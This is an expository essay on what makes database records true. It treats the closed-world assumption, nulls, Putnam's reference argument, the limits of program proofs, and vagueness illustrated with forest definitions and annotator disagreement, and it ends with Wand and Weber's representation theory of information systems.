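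A program can also use the rows as axioms to derive further propositions, which are true if the stored propositions are true. *What a Database Really Is* (1998) gives the example that the home of the tutor with staff number 44525 is in Warwickshire.

That "if" is easy to overlook. BRCommunity's *The Question of Meaning* says explicitly that we assume the rows to be true "by convention". A manual from the database company Teradata gives a worse reason, which is that integrity constraints would have kept out any false rows. Integrity constraints are rules that the software checks when somebody enters data, for instance that no two employees share a number or that every department code appears in the list of departments. They would stop a clerk from putting Ben in a department that doesn't exist, but not from putting him in Sales when he works in Accounts.

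### What a missing row means

Databases contain few negative sentences. An airline lists the flights it runs, but not the pairs of cities it doesn't connect. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, asked what justifies concluding from such a list that Air Canada flight 103 does not go from Vancouver to Toulouse.

Suppose that a firm's door system has four people on file, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, and that the firm's employee table has rows for only the first three. A manager asks which of the four are not employees. Under what Reiter called the open-world assumption, a program may answer only with what it can prove from the database. The three rows don't imply anything about Dev, so the answer is an empty list. Under the closed-world assumption, the program first adds negative sentences by this rule:

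For every predicate P and every list of names *t*, if the database does not entail P(*t*), add not-P(*t*).

The database does not entail Employee(Dev), so the program adds not-Employee(Dev) and answers "Dev".

The rule uses "entail" rather than "contain" because a database may include general rules as well as rows. In Reiter's inventory example, one general rule is that Foobar Inc. supplies all widgets. No row records that Foobar supplies a particular widget, but this follows from the general rule, so adding its negation would be a mistake.

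*Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter 1981) combines the closed-world assumption with two others. The domain closure assumption is that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist, and the unique name assumption is that different names stand for different individuals. The payroll with three payment rows did not record that nobody else worked at the firm, and together these assumptions fill that gap only by assuming that nobody else did. If Dev started work on Monday and nobody has entered him yet, the answer "Dev is not an employee" is false even though every row in the employee table is true.

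The closed-world assumption is itself a claim about the world, so anyone who relies on it should have a reason to believe it. Reiter said it presumes total knowledge of the domain, and he thought most applications justified this. The assumption seems right for an airline's timetable, because the airline decides which flights exist. It would be dangerous for a hospital's allergy table, where a missing row may only mean that nobody asked the patient.

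The assumption can also fail for purely logical reasons. Suppose the firm knows that Ana or Ben is the fire warden but has lost the form that says which:

1. The database contains the sentence "Warden(Ana) or Warden(Ben)" and nothing else about wardens.
2. It does not entail Warden(Ana), because Ben might be the only warden. So the rule adds not-Warden(Ana).
3. It does not entail Warden(Ben), because Ana might be the only warden. So the rule adds not-Warden(Ben).
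4. The database now implies that one of them is the warden and that neither of them is.

The closed-world assumption made the original, consistent database contradictory. Reiter proved that this can't happen to a consistent Horn database, in which no sentence offers a choice between positive claims. Plain rows and rules such as "if Ana supervises Ben, Ben reports to Ana" meet this condition. For other databases, later researchers weakened the assumption so that a program adds a negation only if it holds in every minimal model. A minimal model makes no more atomic sentences true than it needs to. In the example, only Ana is warden in one minimal model and only Ben is in the other, so the program adds neither "Ana is not the warden" nor "Ben is not the warden", but it does add "Carla is not the warden".

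The open-world reading is usual on the web, and RDF, the web's standard format for simple statements, follows it. If a web page lists Ana, Ben and Carla as employees of a firm, another page may list Dev, and neither publisher has promised a complete list. A program that reads only the first page should therefore treat Dev's employment as unknown. As a result, it can almost never answer questions like "who doesn't work here?" or "how many people work here?" unless somebody has published a statement that the list is complete.

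### What an empty cell means

A row can also be missing a value, and database designers mark the gap with a null. People use nulls to represent different situations. Suppose the employee table has a column for the date someone left the firm, and Ben's row has a null there.

| What the null might mean | What would settle the matter |
|---|---|
| Ben has left, but nobody has recorded when | His departure, which took place on some particular date |
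| Ben has not left, so there is no date to record | His still working there, together with there having been no departure |
| Nobody has checked whether Ben has left | Either of the above |

Ben should get his wages this month on one of these readings but not on the other, and nothing in the cell shows which is meant. The reading on which there is no date also expresses a negative truth, and it is difficult to find a truthmaker for a negative truth.

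SQL, the standard language for querying databases, treats an ordinary comparison with a null as neither true nor false. If Ben's leaving date is null, he won't appear in a search for everyone whose leaving date is before January 2026, or in a search for everyone whose leaving date is *not* before January 2026. But if Ben has left, his actual leaving date is either before January 2026 or not, so one of the two lists wrongly omits him.

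A null that means "unknown" also brings back the problem of the fire warden. If Ben left last year in an unknown month, his row means "Ben left in January, or in February, or in March", and so on through December. The database doesn't entail any particular month, so under the closed-world assumption all twelve are false, which contradicts the fact that he left last year. Designers could avoid this by recording separately whether someone has left and when, so that a null in the date column would have only one meaning.

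### Every table is true in its own model

We can build a structure in Tarski's sense from the South African register entries that recorded marriages between strangers. The domain contains everyone with an identity number, and "Married" stands for the set of pairs that have a row. Every row, including the forged ones, is true in a structure built this way, because the rows determine which pairs count as married. A row's truth in the structure therefore gives no evidence that the two people are married.

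Truth in a structure would be truth about the world if the structure were the right one, in which "Married" stands for the set of couples who really are married. But the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that it is much harder than it seems to explain what makes a structure the right one for these symbols.

Putnam's argument is easiest to follow on the toy language. Replace each person with the next one round a circle, so that Ben replaces Ana, Carla replaces Ben, and Ana replaces Carla. Make the replacement everywhere, in what the names stand for and in the set for "Paid":

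| Symbol | Original interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Ana | Ben |
| *b* | Ben | Carla |
| "Paid" | Ana and Ben | Ben and Carla |

Paid(*a*) was true because Ana was in the set, and it is still true because Ben is in the new set. Paid(*b*) is true in both columns. "For all *x*, Paid(*x*)" was false because Carla was not in the old set, and it is still false because Ana is not in the new one. In general, a person was in the old set exactly when that person's replacement is in the new one, so no atomic sentence changes its truth value. Tarski's clauses determine the truth values of all other sentences from satisfaction for atomic formulas, so those truth values don't change either.

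Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, illustrates the same argument with three animals, two of them cats, and proves the result for any nontrivial structure. Versions of the argument go back at least to Gottlob Frege in 1893. The result implies that the truth values of all the sentences in a language do not determine what its words refer to. Even if a payroll contained every true sentence its vocabulary can express, that alone would not make *a* a name for Ana.

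Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, argued against metaphysical realism, not against the idea that words refer to particular things. His main target was the realist claim that a theory might pass every test humans could ever apply and still be false. He pointed out that such a theory is at least consistent, so it has a model. If the world has as many objects as the model, we can pair them off and reinterpret the theory's words so that the theory is true of the world. A realist who says the theory might "really" be false must explain why this interpretation is not the intended one.

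Dropping correspondence and talking only of truthmakers doesn't help. Button shows that one can shuffle truthmakers too, for instance by pairing "Ana is paid" with Ben's being paid and "Ben is paid" with Ana's being paid. A truthmaker theorist will object that Ben's being paid doesn't necessitate that Ana is paid. The objection is reasonable, but it assumes that "Ana" already refers to Ana, which the theorist needs to explain.

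### Causes and natural classes

Many philosophers reply that causes connect words with things. On a causal theory of reference, Ben's employee number refers to Ben because a personnel officer issued it to him when he joined, and his badge and tax forms carry it as a result. The shuffled interpretation assigns the number to Carla, who has no such causal connection to it.

The theory has to specify which causes matter. In the earlier example, a clerk picked Ana and Ben from a list by mistake. Papers about another couple caused the row to exist, yet the row is about Ana and Ben because it contains their identity numbers. The relevant causal chain must therefore start when the state issued those identity numbers. Button adds that the theory doesn't help with things that have no causes or effects. If numbers have none, the theory cannot explain why "50K" in Joe's row stands for 50,000 rather than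 another number.

For a database, the causal reply requires procedures more than data. Someone has to issue each identifier to a particular person or thing, and nobody should give a former employee's number to a new employee, because both would then have a causal claim to it. There also has to be a way to trace the number back to the person, such as a badge with a photograph.

Putnam thought the causal theory was no help, because it is a puzzle how the word "causes" refers to one relation and not another. If the firm adds a table that records who issued each number and to whom, its rows are more sentences, and the shuffle reinterprets "issued to" along with everything else. Philosophers call this the "just more theory" response.

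Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, gave what seems to be the right answer. The requirement is that an interpretation conform to the actual causes, not that it make our theory of causes come out true. The officer handed Ben his badge, and this event can connect Ben with his number whether or not anyone describes it. Lewis admitted that this answer won't win the debate, since a challenger can always ask how its words refer, but he thought a person could lose under those rules and still be right. For designers, this means that a table recording where identifiers came from is useful as evidence but can't replace issuing them properly.

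Lewis himself proposed a different constraint to fix reference, which he called eligibility. He argued that some classes have members that are objectively alike, while most are miscellaneous, and that words tend to refer to the less miscellaneous ones. His example of a poor candidate is an object made up of his coffee, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. Eligibility comes in degrees, and properties in physics such as mass and charge have the most. Cats and pencils are less eligible, because describing them in physical terms would require a long definition, but they are far more eligible than a random collection. The correct interpretation best balances choosing eligible referents with making our overall theory true.

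This requires a database with headings that stand for real similarities. "Blood group" and "chemical element" do well by this standard, while the set containing Ben and Carla is a poor meaning for "Paid" because only one of them has been paid. But naturalness does much less to settle what names stand for. Suppose the firm pays all three employees and its database contains nothing else about them. Shuffling them then leaves the set for "Paid" unchanged, so the shuffled interpretation is just as natural as the original, although *a* now stands for Ben. Lewis's constraint might explain what a column means, but it can't explain whose number is in the row, which requires something like the causal reply. Lewis was happy to include causal descriptions in the theory that an interpretation should make true. Button also doubts that a single interpretation is always the most natural.

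Bas van Fraassen argued that the apparent paradox disappears once we consider who is using a language and what for. Payroll staff use *a* to pay Ana, without first choosing among interpretations. This describes the office fairly but doesn't explain much about the software, which would handle the symbols in the same way if *a* stood for Ben.

### Proving a program correct

Even if every symbol refers to the right thing, the model may leave something out. Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) begins with such a case. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who met to assess the threat were sceptical, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. The Moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals back to earth.

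Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher at Xerox and Stanford, wrote his paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war. He asked whether proving the warning system correct would have prevented the false alarm. Such a proof compares a program with a specification. The specification describes what the program should achieve, and the program gives the steps for achieving it. The proof shows that following the steps will produce a result that meets the description.

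Smith's example is a program that finds factors. Given a number C, it must produce A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes the program, proves that it meets this specification, and runs it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof is valid, because 1 × 14 = 14, but the programmer forgot to exclude 1. If she adds this condition and proves the new program correct, it may return −1 and −14.

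Smith argued that the proof establishes that two formal descriptions agree. He thought that computer scientists should call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Both descriptions depend on a model, which picks out some features of the world and ignores the rest. Traffic lights with metal detectors under the road, for example, rely on a model in which vehicles contain plenty of metal, so cyclists are left waiting. Logicians' model theory covers the relation between the program and the model, but not the relation between the model and the world, which is where the system at Thule failed. Its designers had not predicted an echo from the Moon, so any specification they wrote would probably have left it out too, and a perfect proof would not have revealed the omission.

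This problem differs from Putnam's. The system's word for missiles may have referred to missiles, and the report was false because there weren't any. Smith said that nobody had a theory of the relation between models and the world. That is too strong if that relation includes reference, since causal theories of reference already existed, but none of them would have helped the designers see that they needed to consider the Moon.

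Some of his other reasons for caution are out of date. In 1985 no one could verify a program longer than a few hundred lines, and researchers have since verified whole compilers and the core of an operating system. But longer proofs do not narrow the gap between the model and the world. Nancy Leveson, an expert on software safety, made the same point in a later column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, writing that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" and that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

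Smith also described an operator who loaded a spare computer with a training tape that simulated a full-scale Soviet attack. When the main computer had a problem, the spare took over automatically, and for some tense moments people mistook the simulation for a real attack. The tape expressed propositions about missiles that nobody had asserted. A proof about the program that read the tape would not have prevented the mistake, since the program would have processed real warnings in the same way.

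Smith thought simulations can't close the gap either, because programmers build them from the same kind of model. He had more hope for systems that act on the world and detect what happens. A factory robot that reaches for a wheel on a conveyor belt can use force sensors to check whether the wheel was where its model placed it. The sensor reading is another record that can be wrong, but unlike the result of a simulation, it depends on where the wheel is.

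## Vague and ambiguous categories

Nobody can check how many books a library owns until somebody decides what counts as one book. If the library has three copies of *Ulysses* and two of *Emma*, it has two books or five, depending on whether a book is a title or a physical object. In *Data and Reality*, Kent (1978) asked what counts as one thing in business files, such as personnel and inventory records. He found so many puzzles of this kind that he doubted whether any formal system could model information adequately.

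Librarians have since dealt with the puzzle about books by separating the meanings of the word. *A book is a book is a book* distinguishes the work *Ulysses* from its first Paris edition and from the copy on somebody's table. A catalogue that makes these distinctions can record two works and five copies on the same shelf. Kent concluded that in an absolute sense "there is no singular objective reality", but his question about books doesn't support this. The counts differ only because "book" has more than one meaning, and the same shelf makes both of them true.

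### Ambiguity, vagueness and context

A term is ambiguous if it has several meanings. Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, merge and combine their employee tables. Alder's table lists only people with employment contracts, so it leaves out the firm's 30 contractors, but Birch's table includes its 20 contractors.

| | Alder | Birch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows in the employee table | 120 | 80 | 200 |
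| People with employment contracts | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| The same people plus contractors | 150 | 80 | 230 |

"Alder has 120 employees" and "Birch has 80 employees" are each true in that firm's sense of "employee", but "The merged firm has 200 employees" is false in both senses, even though every row is true and the addition is correct. This is equivocation, as in an argument from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*: no child should work, everyone is somebody's child, so nobody should work. The firms can correct the mistake by using separate terms, provided that Alder kept a list of its contractors. They also have to answer Kent's question. If four of Birch's contractors have employment contracts with Alder, the 200 rows describe only 196 people, and the 230 in the last line should be 226.

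A term is vague if it has borderline cases. If trees cover a fifth of a plot of land, the plot may be neither clearly a forest nor clearly something else, however carefully anyone surveys it. A speaker can resolve an ambiguity by saying which meaning she intended, but this doesn't work for the vagueness of "forest", because none of the word's ordinary meanings has an exact limit. The two problems also affect confidence differently. A surveyor who learns that a plot is a borderline case should become less sure of her entry, but Alder's personnel manager has no reason to doubt her headcount when she learns that Birch uses "employee" in another sense.

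Whether a claim is true can also depend on context or purpose. Smith and Brogaard (2000), in *A Unified Theory of Truth and Reference*, give the example "This glass is empty". The sentence is true when a thirsty man says it after draining the glass, but false when a hygiene inspector says it of the same glass under a microscope, because she can't ignore the traces of water, soap and grease on the sides. Similarly, a fuel tank with a thin film left in it is empty for a clerk who orders deliveries but not for a welder about to cut it open. Specifying the purpose helps, but some films of fuel will still be borderline cases for the welder.

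### The heap

The usual way to show that vagueness is a serious problem is the paradox of the heap, or sorites, which probably goes back to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the fourth century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) presents it as a long chain of "if" sentences:

1. A single grain of wheat is not a heap.
2. If one grain is not a heap, neither are two.
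3. If two grains are not a heap, neither are three.
4. The same holds at every later step, up to a million.
5. So a million grains are not a heap.

The steps look undeniable, but the conclusion is false. One can build such an argument for any word that clearly applies at one end of a series, clearly doesn't apply at the other, and never seems to stop applying between one item and the next. For example, felling one tree never seems to turn a forest into something else, but if it never does, then bare ground is a forest. The alternative seems to be that at some point felling a single tree makes the difference, which is also hard to believe.

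### Three theories of one borderline record

Suppose a land register contains the row Forest(Plot 17) and trees cover 20% of the plot. Suppose also that competent speakers could reasonably set the minimum tree cover for a forest anywhere from 10% to 30%. Is the row true, and if so, what makes it true?

Epistemicists think that the row is either true or false but that nobody can find out which. They hold that "forest" has an exact limit, say 18.3%. Timothy Williamson, a leading epistemicist, holds that the limit depends on how people are disposed to use the word. Nobody knows all of these dispositions or how they combine to fix a limit, so a surveyor who calls Plot 17 a forest could be right only by luck. The theory has the great advantage of requiring no change to ordinary logic.

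If the limit is 18.3%, the obvious truthmaker for the row is the plot's 20% tree cover, together with whatever gives "forest" its meaning. But critics ask what could make a plot with 18.3% cover a forest when one with 18.2% is not. Roy Sorensen, another epistemicist, answers that nothing does. He thinks borderline truths have no truthmakers, and that this is why nobody can know them.

Jago (2013), in *The Problem with Truthmaker-Gap Epistemicism*, objects that Sorensen's answer leaves no room for borderline cases of "borderline". There do seem to be some, since it is no easier to say where the borderline plots begin than where the forests end. In the following summary of his argument, "clearly" means "not as a borderline matter":

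1. According to Sorensen, an ordinary claim about the world is clearly true exactly when it has a truthmaker.
2. If something exists, it clearly exists, because the thing itself makes "it exists" true.
3. If something makes a claim true, it clearly does so, because truthmakers necessitate truths and what is necessary is never borderline.
4. So if a claim is clearly true, it is clearly the case that it is clearly true.

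Dropping necessitation would block step 3, but Jago argues that Sorensen can't drop it. If Plot 17 itself made the row true whenever it was a forest, then every forest would be a clear case of a forest. The argument seems to work, so epistemicists need a different account of what makes the difference at 18.3%. Their best option is probably to appeal to how people use the word, although it is hard to believe that this use is so precise.

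Supervaluationists deny that there is a hidden limit. They say that "forest" has many admissible sharpenings, that is, acceptable ways of making it precise. A sentence is true only if it is true on every admissible sharpening, and false only if it is false on every one. For Plot 17 this gives the following results:

| Lower limit for a forest | "Plot 17 is a forest" | "Plot 17 is not a forest" | "Plot 17 is a forest or it is not" |
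|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | true | false | true |
| 15% | true | false | true |
| 25% | false | true | true |
| 30% | false | true | true |
| Overall | neither | neither | true |

The row is therefore neither true nor false. The "or" sentence is still true, although neither of its parts is. The fire warden example had a similar pattern, but there the firm had merely lost the form that named the warden. Supervaluationists think nothing is missing in the case of Plot 17.

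This breaks the rule that "p or q" is true only if p is true or q is true. *Supervaluationism* (Dorr 2005) gives an example that makes the result easier to accept. A patch may be on the border between red and pink, so that neither "it is not red" nor "it is not pink" is clearly true. Yet "it is either not red or not pink" seems true, since nothing is both. Not every "or" sentence with two indeterminate parts is true, however. If Plot 18 has 15% tree cover, "Plot 17 is a forest or Plot 18 is" is true at a limit of 10% and false at 30%, so it is neither. *Vagueness without truth functionality?* (Donnelly 2025) points out that whether such a sentence is true depends on its content. In SQL, by contrast, even "p or not-p" is neither true nor false when p compares a null with a date.

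For a supervaluationist, Forest(Plot 17) needs no truthmaker because it is not true. The "or" sentence is true, and the plot's 20% tree cover is a good candidate for its truthmaker. The tree cover makes one part of the sentence true whichever limit one chooses, but which part depends on the limit. Supervaluationists who accept the tree cover as the truthmaker must reject the principle in Restall's ice floe argument that whatever makes an "or" sentence true does so by making one of its parts true.

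A worse difficulty comes from Tarski's requirement on definitions of truth:

1. "Plot 17 is a forest" is true if and only if Plot 17 is a forest.
2. Plot 17 is a forest or it is not.
3. So either "Plot 17 is a forest" is true or "Plot 17 is not a forest" is true.

Supervaluationists accept 2 and deny 3, so they have to give up 1. This should worry correspondence theorists, because 1 is about the least they could ask for. Supervaluationists also have to accept that there is a last tree whose removal ends a forest, since this is true on every sharpening, while denying of each particular tree that it is the one.

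*Vague, So Untrue* takes the more drastic view that a sentence must have a unique meaning to be true or false, and that context rarely if ever removes all vagueness. On this view, what people say is rarely if ever true, and databases would contain hardly any true rows. Supervaluation seems preferable because it lets a row about dense jungle be true.

Degree theorists give the row a value between 0 (wholly false) and 1 (wholly true). Under the usual rules, the value of "not p" is 1 minus the value of p, "p or q" takes the higher of the two values, and "p and q" takes the lower. If truth rises evenly from 0 at 10% tree cover to 1 at 30%, Forest(Plot 17) has the value 0.5, and the same claim about a plot with 19.9% cover has the value 0.495. Each step of the sorites argument therefore lowers the value only slightly, but the reductions add up. The truthmaker is again the tree cover, and the view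 is appealing because it lets truth vary by degree as tree cover does.

However, "Plot 17 is a forest and is not a forest" also gets 0.5, and a contradiction hardly seems half true. Nothing about the plot makes 0.5 a better value than 0.6. The theory also introduces new sharp limits, such as the exact tree cover at which a plot becomes wholly a forest. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury complained that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". A single scale may not be possible, since a plot of scattered tall trees and a plot of dense low ones may be forests in different respects, with neither more of a forest than the other.

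All of these theories have serious problems. Supervaluation seems to describe Plot 17 best, because it locates the uncertainty in the word rather than in the trees. But the sentence "trees cover about 20% of Plot 17" is true on any of the theories, and a surveyor can measure its truthmaker.

### How much forest there is

The limits of 10% and 30% tree cover come from the United Nations climate convention, which allows definitions of "forest" across that range. In *Conservation policy and the measurement of forests* (2015), Sexton, Noojipady and colleagues investigated why satellite-based estimates of the world's forest area varied from 32.1 to 41.4 million square kilometres. When they applied both limits to the same map of tree cover, the forest area differed by 19.3 million square kilometres, which is about 13% of the Earth's land and about twice the gap between the satellite estimates.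 In the tropics alone, the land that counted as forest only under the 10% limit held 45.2 billion tonnes of carbon, which they valued at US$1 trillion. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Is That a Forest?*, most of the difference comes from places with intermediate tree cover, such as savannahs, shrublands and boreal taiga.

Sexton and colleagues blamed ambiguity in the word "forest", and "ambiguity" is the right term for what they measured. They counted more than 800 official definitions that could be applied to satellite data, all of which specify a percentage of tree cover. Each total is true under its own definition, like the headcounts at Alder and Birch. Governments have made a vague word ambiguous by defining it precisely in many different ways.

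The problem persists despite better satellites. Mongabay's *Scientists can't agree on where the world's forests are* (2026) reports a comparison of ten widely used datasets by Sarah Castle, Peter Newton and colleagues. Only about 26% of the area classified as forest in at least one dataset was classified as forest in all ten. Converting the maps to a common spatial scale improved agreement only modestly. The datasets disagree partly because they define forest differently, so an analyst who combines "forest" data from several of them may repeat, on a much larger scale, the mistake in the merged employee table.

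### When annotators disagree

Developers of machine-learning systems often pay annotators to label examples. The majority label usually becomes the ground truth, the reference answer for scoring the system. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in several Arabic dialects, describes the traditional assumption that every item has one correct label and that disagreement is noise. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) traces one influential method to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 showed how to estimate the true labels and each annotator's reliability together. Their method makes sense if there is a true label to find, but it will still produce an answer if ten annotators disagree about Plot 17.

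The cause of a disagreement between annotators therefore matters. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates several causes, which can be illustrated by people labelling aerial photographs as forest or not forest. An annotator may ignore the instructions, which is an error. The instructions may not specify how much tree cover a forest needs, which the paper calls ambiguity. A cloud may hide the ground, so the photograph doesn't contain enough information. In other tasks, such as judging whether a remark is sexist, the answer may depend on the annotator's values. The paper recommends retraining or removing annotators who make errors, but rewriting ambiguous instructions. Retraining people who disagree about Plot 17 might make them agree without making any of them more accurate.

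There is good evidence that much disagreement among annotators is not error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people rated or compared answers from language models. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than 25% of those cases were pure annotation error. But vague categories did not necessarily cause the rest. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) points out that annotators sometimes have to draw on their own beliefs and experiences, and two people may understand a question in the same way but prefer different answers.

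*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) comes closer to separating the causes by measuring error against two standards. When the standard was a consensus label for each item, the main source of item-level error was ambiguity in the item's meaning, and other features of the text explained almost nothing. When the standard was each annotator's own assessment of their answers, disagreement mostly reflected stable differences between annotators. The paper concludes that this challenges the common belief that more or better data would resolve disagreement. One would also expect stable differences if each annotator had settled on a different sharpening, with one consistently calling a plot a forest from 12% tree cover and another from 25%.

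The size of a disagreement can also help show whether it comes from a vague boundary or a mistake. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes labels one category away from the true one, which typically reflect minor disagreements about a boundary, from labels further away. If two annotators call the same tree cover "sparse" and "medium", they probably disagree about the boundary, but if they choose "none" and "dense", someone has probably made a mistake.

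Borderline items also make scores misleading. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show borderline forests. A program that labels the other 900 correctly and matches the majority on half of the borderline ones will score 95%. If the supervaluationists are right, none of its labels for the remaining 50 photographs is false, even though the score makes them look like failures to recognise forests.

Some researchers avoid this by keeping the whole distribution of labels. If six of ten annotators call a plot a forest and a program gives "forest" a probability of 0.9, the program is right by majority vote. But the Manhattan distance between the two distributions, the sum of the absolute differences, is |0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6, where 0 is a perfect match. This score preserves more information, but *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* objects that such measures test whether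 a program matches the human distribution, not whether it makes good decisions. The share of annotators who chose "forest", also 0.6, should not be treated as the degree to which the plot is a forest, because the plot could be a clear case if the other four annotators overlooked trees in the shadow of a hill.

### Stating the threshold

A database designer can mostly avoid these problems by defining the category in the schema. If the schema defines "forest" as land with at least 10% tree cover, then the trees on Plot 17 make Forest(Plot 17) true. The definition gives the row a definite meaning, and anyone who reads it knows what to check.

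But the definition changes what the row is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one should judge a stipulated limit by its simplicity, its usefulness and how closely it follows ordinary usage, not by whether it is true. A government that lowered its limit from 30% to 10% would record more forest without planting any trees. The new total would be true under the new definition, but a newspaper that reported an increase in forest would mislead its readers.

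A limit also hides changes that don't cross it. A plot whose tree cover fell from 80% to 15% would still count as forest under a 10% limit. The World Resources Institute warns that overly inclusive definitions can obscure the loss of tall, dense forest. It also criticises the common rule that a forest must cover at least half a hectare. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, where many people clear small patches to grow food, over 20% of the primary forest lost in 2023 was in patches smaller than that. A deforestation record that followed the rule could leave out those losses even if every row were true.

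Some vagueness also remains, because the schema may not say whether a tall shrub is a tree, or exactly where the plot ends. Smith and Brogaard similarly point out that many slightly different pieces of land could equally be called Mont Blanc. This won't matter for most plots, because any reasonable boundary gives a tree cover well above or well below 10%. It matters for plots near that limit, and making the limit more precise doesn't help with those.

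Sexton and colleagues proposed either a single worldwide definition or, preferably, maps of measurable features such as tree cover, canopy height and biomass. The second proposal seems better for databases too. If the register stores "20% tree cover", each user can choose a threshold that suits their purpose, and someone merging two registers can apply the same threshold to both. This works less well for categories such as "sexist remark", which have no obvious quantity to measure.

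Kent thought that people were less likely to agree on a shared view when more of them were involved and their purposes were broader. He considered agreement likely for a warehouse's inventory and less likely for a multinational company that wanted consistent data on its personnel, production, sales and customers. By that standard, agreeing on a definition of "forest" for a climate treaty would be very hard, because the definition has to serve governments with different landscapes and different reasons for counting trees.

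## Information systems as maps of real-world states since the late 1980s

Despite his doubts about formal systems, Kent described an information system as "a model of a small, finite subset of the real world". In the late 1980s the information-systems researchers Yair Wand and Ron Weber began to build a theory on a similar idea. According to their representation theory, the purpose of an information system is to represent the states of some part of the world faithfully and to track them as they change. A shop's order-tracking system is useful because checking a screen is easier than going to the warehouse to look for a parcel. The screen can replace the trip only if it shows what has happened to the parcel.

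Wand and Weber took their account of the world from the physicist and philosopher Mario Bunge, who held that it consists of things with properties. People describe these properties by giving values to attributes such as weight and location, and a thing's state is the set of those values at a given time. Laws rule out some combinations of values, such as a parcel being in the warehouse and on a doorstep at once, and the remaining states are "lawful". An information system is also a thing with states and laws, so its states can be compared with those of the parcels it tracks. This correspondence is closer to Austin's version than to isomorphism. If the code 3 means that a parcel has arrived, a convention links the whole code to the whole situation without matching their parts.

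### Four states of an order

Wand and Wang (1994), in *Anchoring Data Quality Dimensions in Ontological Foundations*, published in final form in 1996, used this picture to define data quality. They complained that earlier writers had defined "accuracy" as "correctness", which only replaces one undefined word with another. On their own definition, a system properly represents part of the world if it meets two conditions:

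1. Every lawful state of the world has at least one lawful state of the system that stands for it.
2. No two states of the world share a state of the system.

The second condition lets a reader infer the real-world state from what the screen shows. Suppose a parcel can be waiting in the warehouse, on its way, delivered or returned, and the system stores a code for each order. The table shows a proper design and four departures from it.

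| | Waiting | On its way | Delivered | Returned | Code that stands for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | none |
| Incomplete | 1 | 2 | 3 | no code | none |
| Ambiguous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | none |
| Meaningless state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Faulty operation | 1 | 3, by mistake | 3 | 4 | none |

An incomplete design has no way to record some real states. Wand and Wang's example is a customer database that can't hold an address outside the United States. Incompleteness can also lead to false records, because a clerk who has no code for a returned parcel may choose the closest available code.

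In an ambiguous design, one code covers several real states. Code 3 then amounts to "delivered or returned", which is true of a returned parcel but doesn't show whether the customer is due a refund. The single hospital code for viral hepatitis has the same defect. (Philosophers would call such a code general rather than ambiguous, because it has one broad meaning instead of several.)

Code 5 is a meaningless state. A row that contains it is neither true nor false, because it doesn't express a proposition. The design can still represent every parcel properly, and the code causes no harm unless somebody enters it.

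In the last row of the table, unlike the others, the design is sound. A clerk has entered 3 for a parcel that is still on a van, an error Wand and Wang call "garbling". A reader will notice that something is wrong if the clerk enters a meaningless code, but will infer an ordinary state that the parcel isn't in if the code is meaningful. Only a row with a meaningful but wrong code is false in the sense that matters to a correspondence theorist.

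A designer can fix the first two defects by adding a code, and the third by adding an integrity constraint that rejects 5. Garbling is harder to prevent, but a designer can choose codes so that many slips produce a meaningless one. Suppose the shop replaces its four codes with 18, 27, 36 and 45 and rejects everything else. Mistyping one digit then can't turn one valid code into another, so a clerk who types 37 instead of 27 gets an error message. Check digits in account numbers work in a similar way. Neither method helps if the clerk types 36 correctly but for the wrong parcel.

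### Keeping up with changes

A row that was true this morning may be false by the afternoon. Wand and Weber proposed four conditions that a system must meet to remain faithful, which make up their state-tracking model:

1. Each real state maps to at least one state of the system.
2. When the shop's own rules change the state of a parcel, the system makes the matching change. If the warehouse sends out all packed parcels at five o'clock, their codes should change from 1 to 2.
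3. When something outside the shop changes the state of a parcel, somebody or something reports it to the system. If a customer sends a parcel back, the system can't work this out for itself.
4. Outside events reach the system in the order in which they happened.

The fourth condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a driver delivers a parcel on Monday while his phone has no signal, and the customer returns it to a shop counter on Tuesday. The counter's report arrives at once, and the driver's arrives on Wednesday. If the system applies reports in the order they arrive, the order's row ends up as "delivered", which is false even though both reports were true.

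Timing also causes trouble when several systems each describe part of the world. Wand and Wang discuss an investment firm that limits its total holdings across several markets. Suppose the limit is £100 million, and the firm holds £60 million in one market and £40 million in another. A trader sells £20 million in the second market and then buys £20 million in the first. If the first market's system updates before the second's, the combined records show £120 million, even though neither system has broken down. The firm never held that total, which exceeds its limit.

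### The world as users see it

Representation theory resembles a correspondence theory, but Wand and Wang qualify it considerably by requiring a system to match the world as its users perceive it, "not 'real' states". If a user perceives the world wrongly, whether by mistake or because someone deceived them, Wand and Wang do not count the resulting record as deficient. When the impostor with Ana's papers married Ben, the officials perceived a wedding between Ana and Ben and recorded that in the register. The data may therefore be flawless by this standard, even though the row is false.

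The restriction makes sense for a theory of design, since a database designer can't stop officials from being deceived. But it makes "correctness" a poor substitute for truth. A row is true only if the observer also observed the world correctly, so an auditor has to check the observation as well as the entry.

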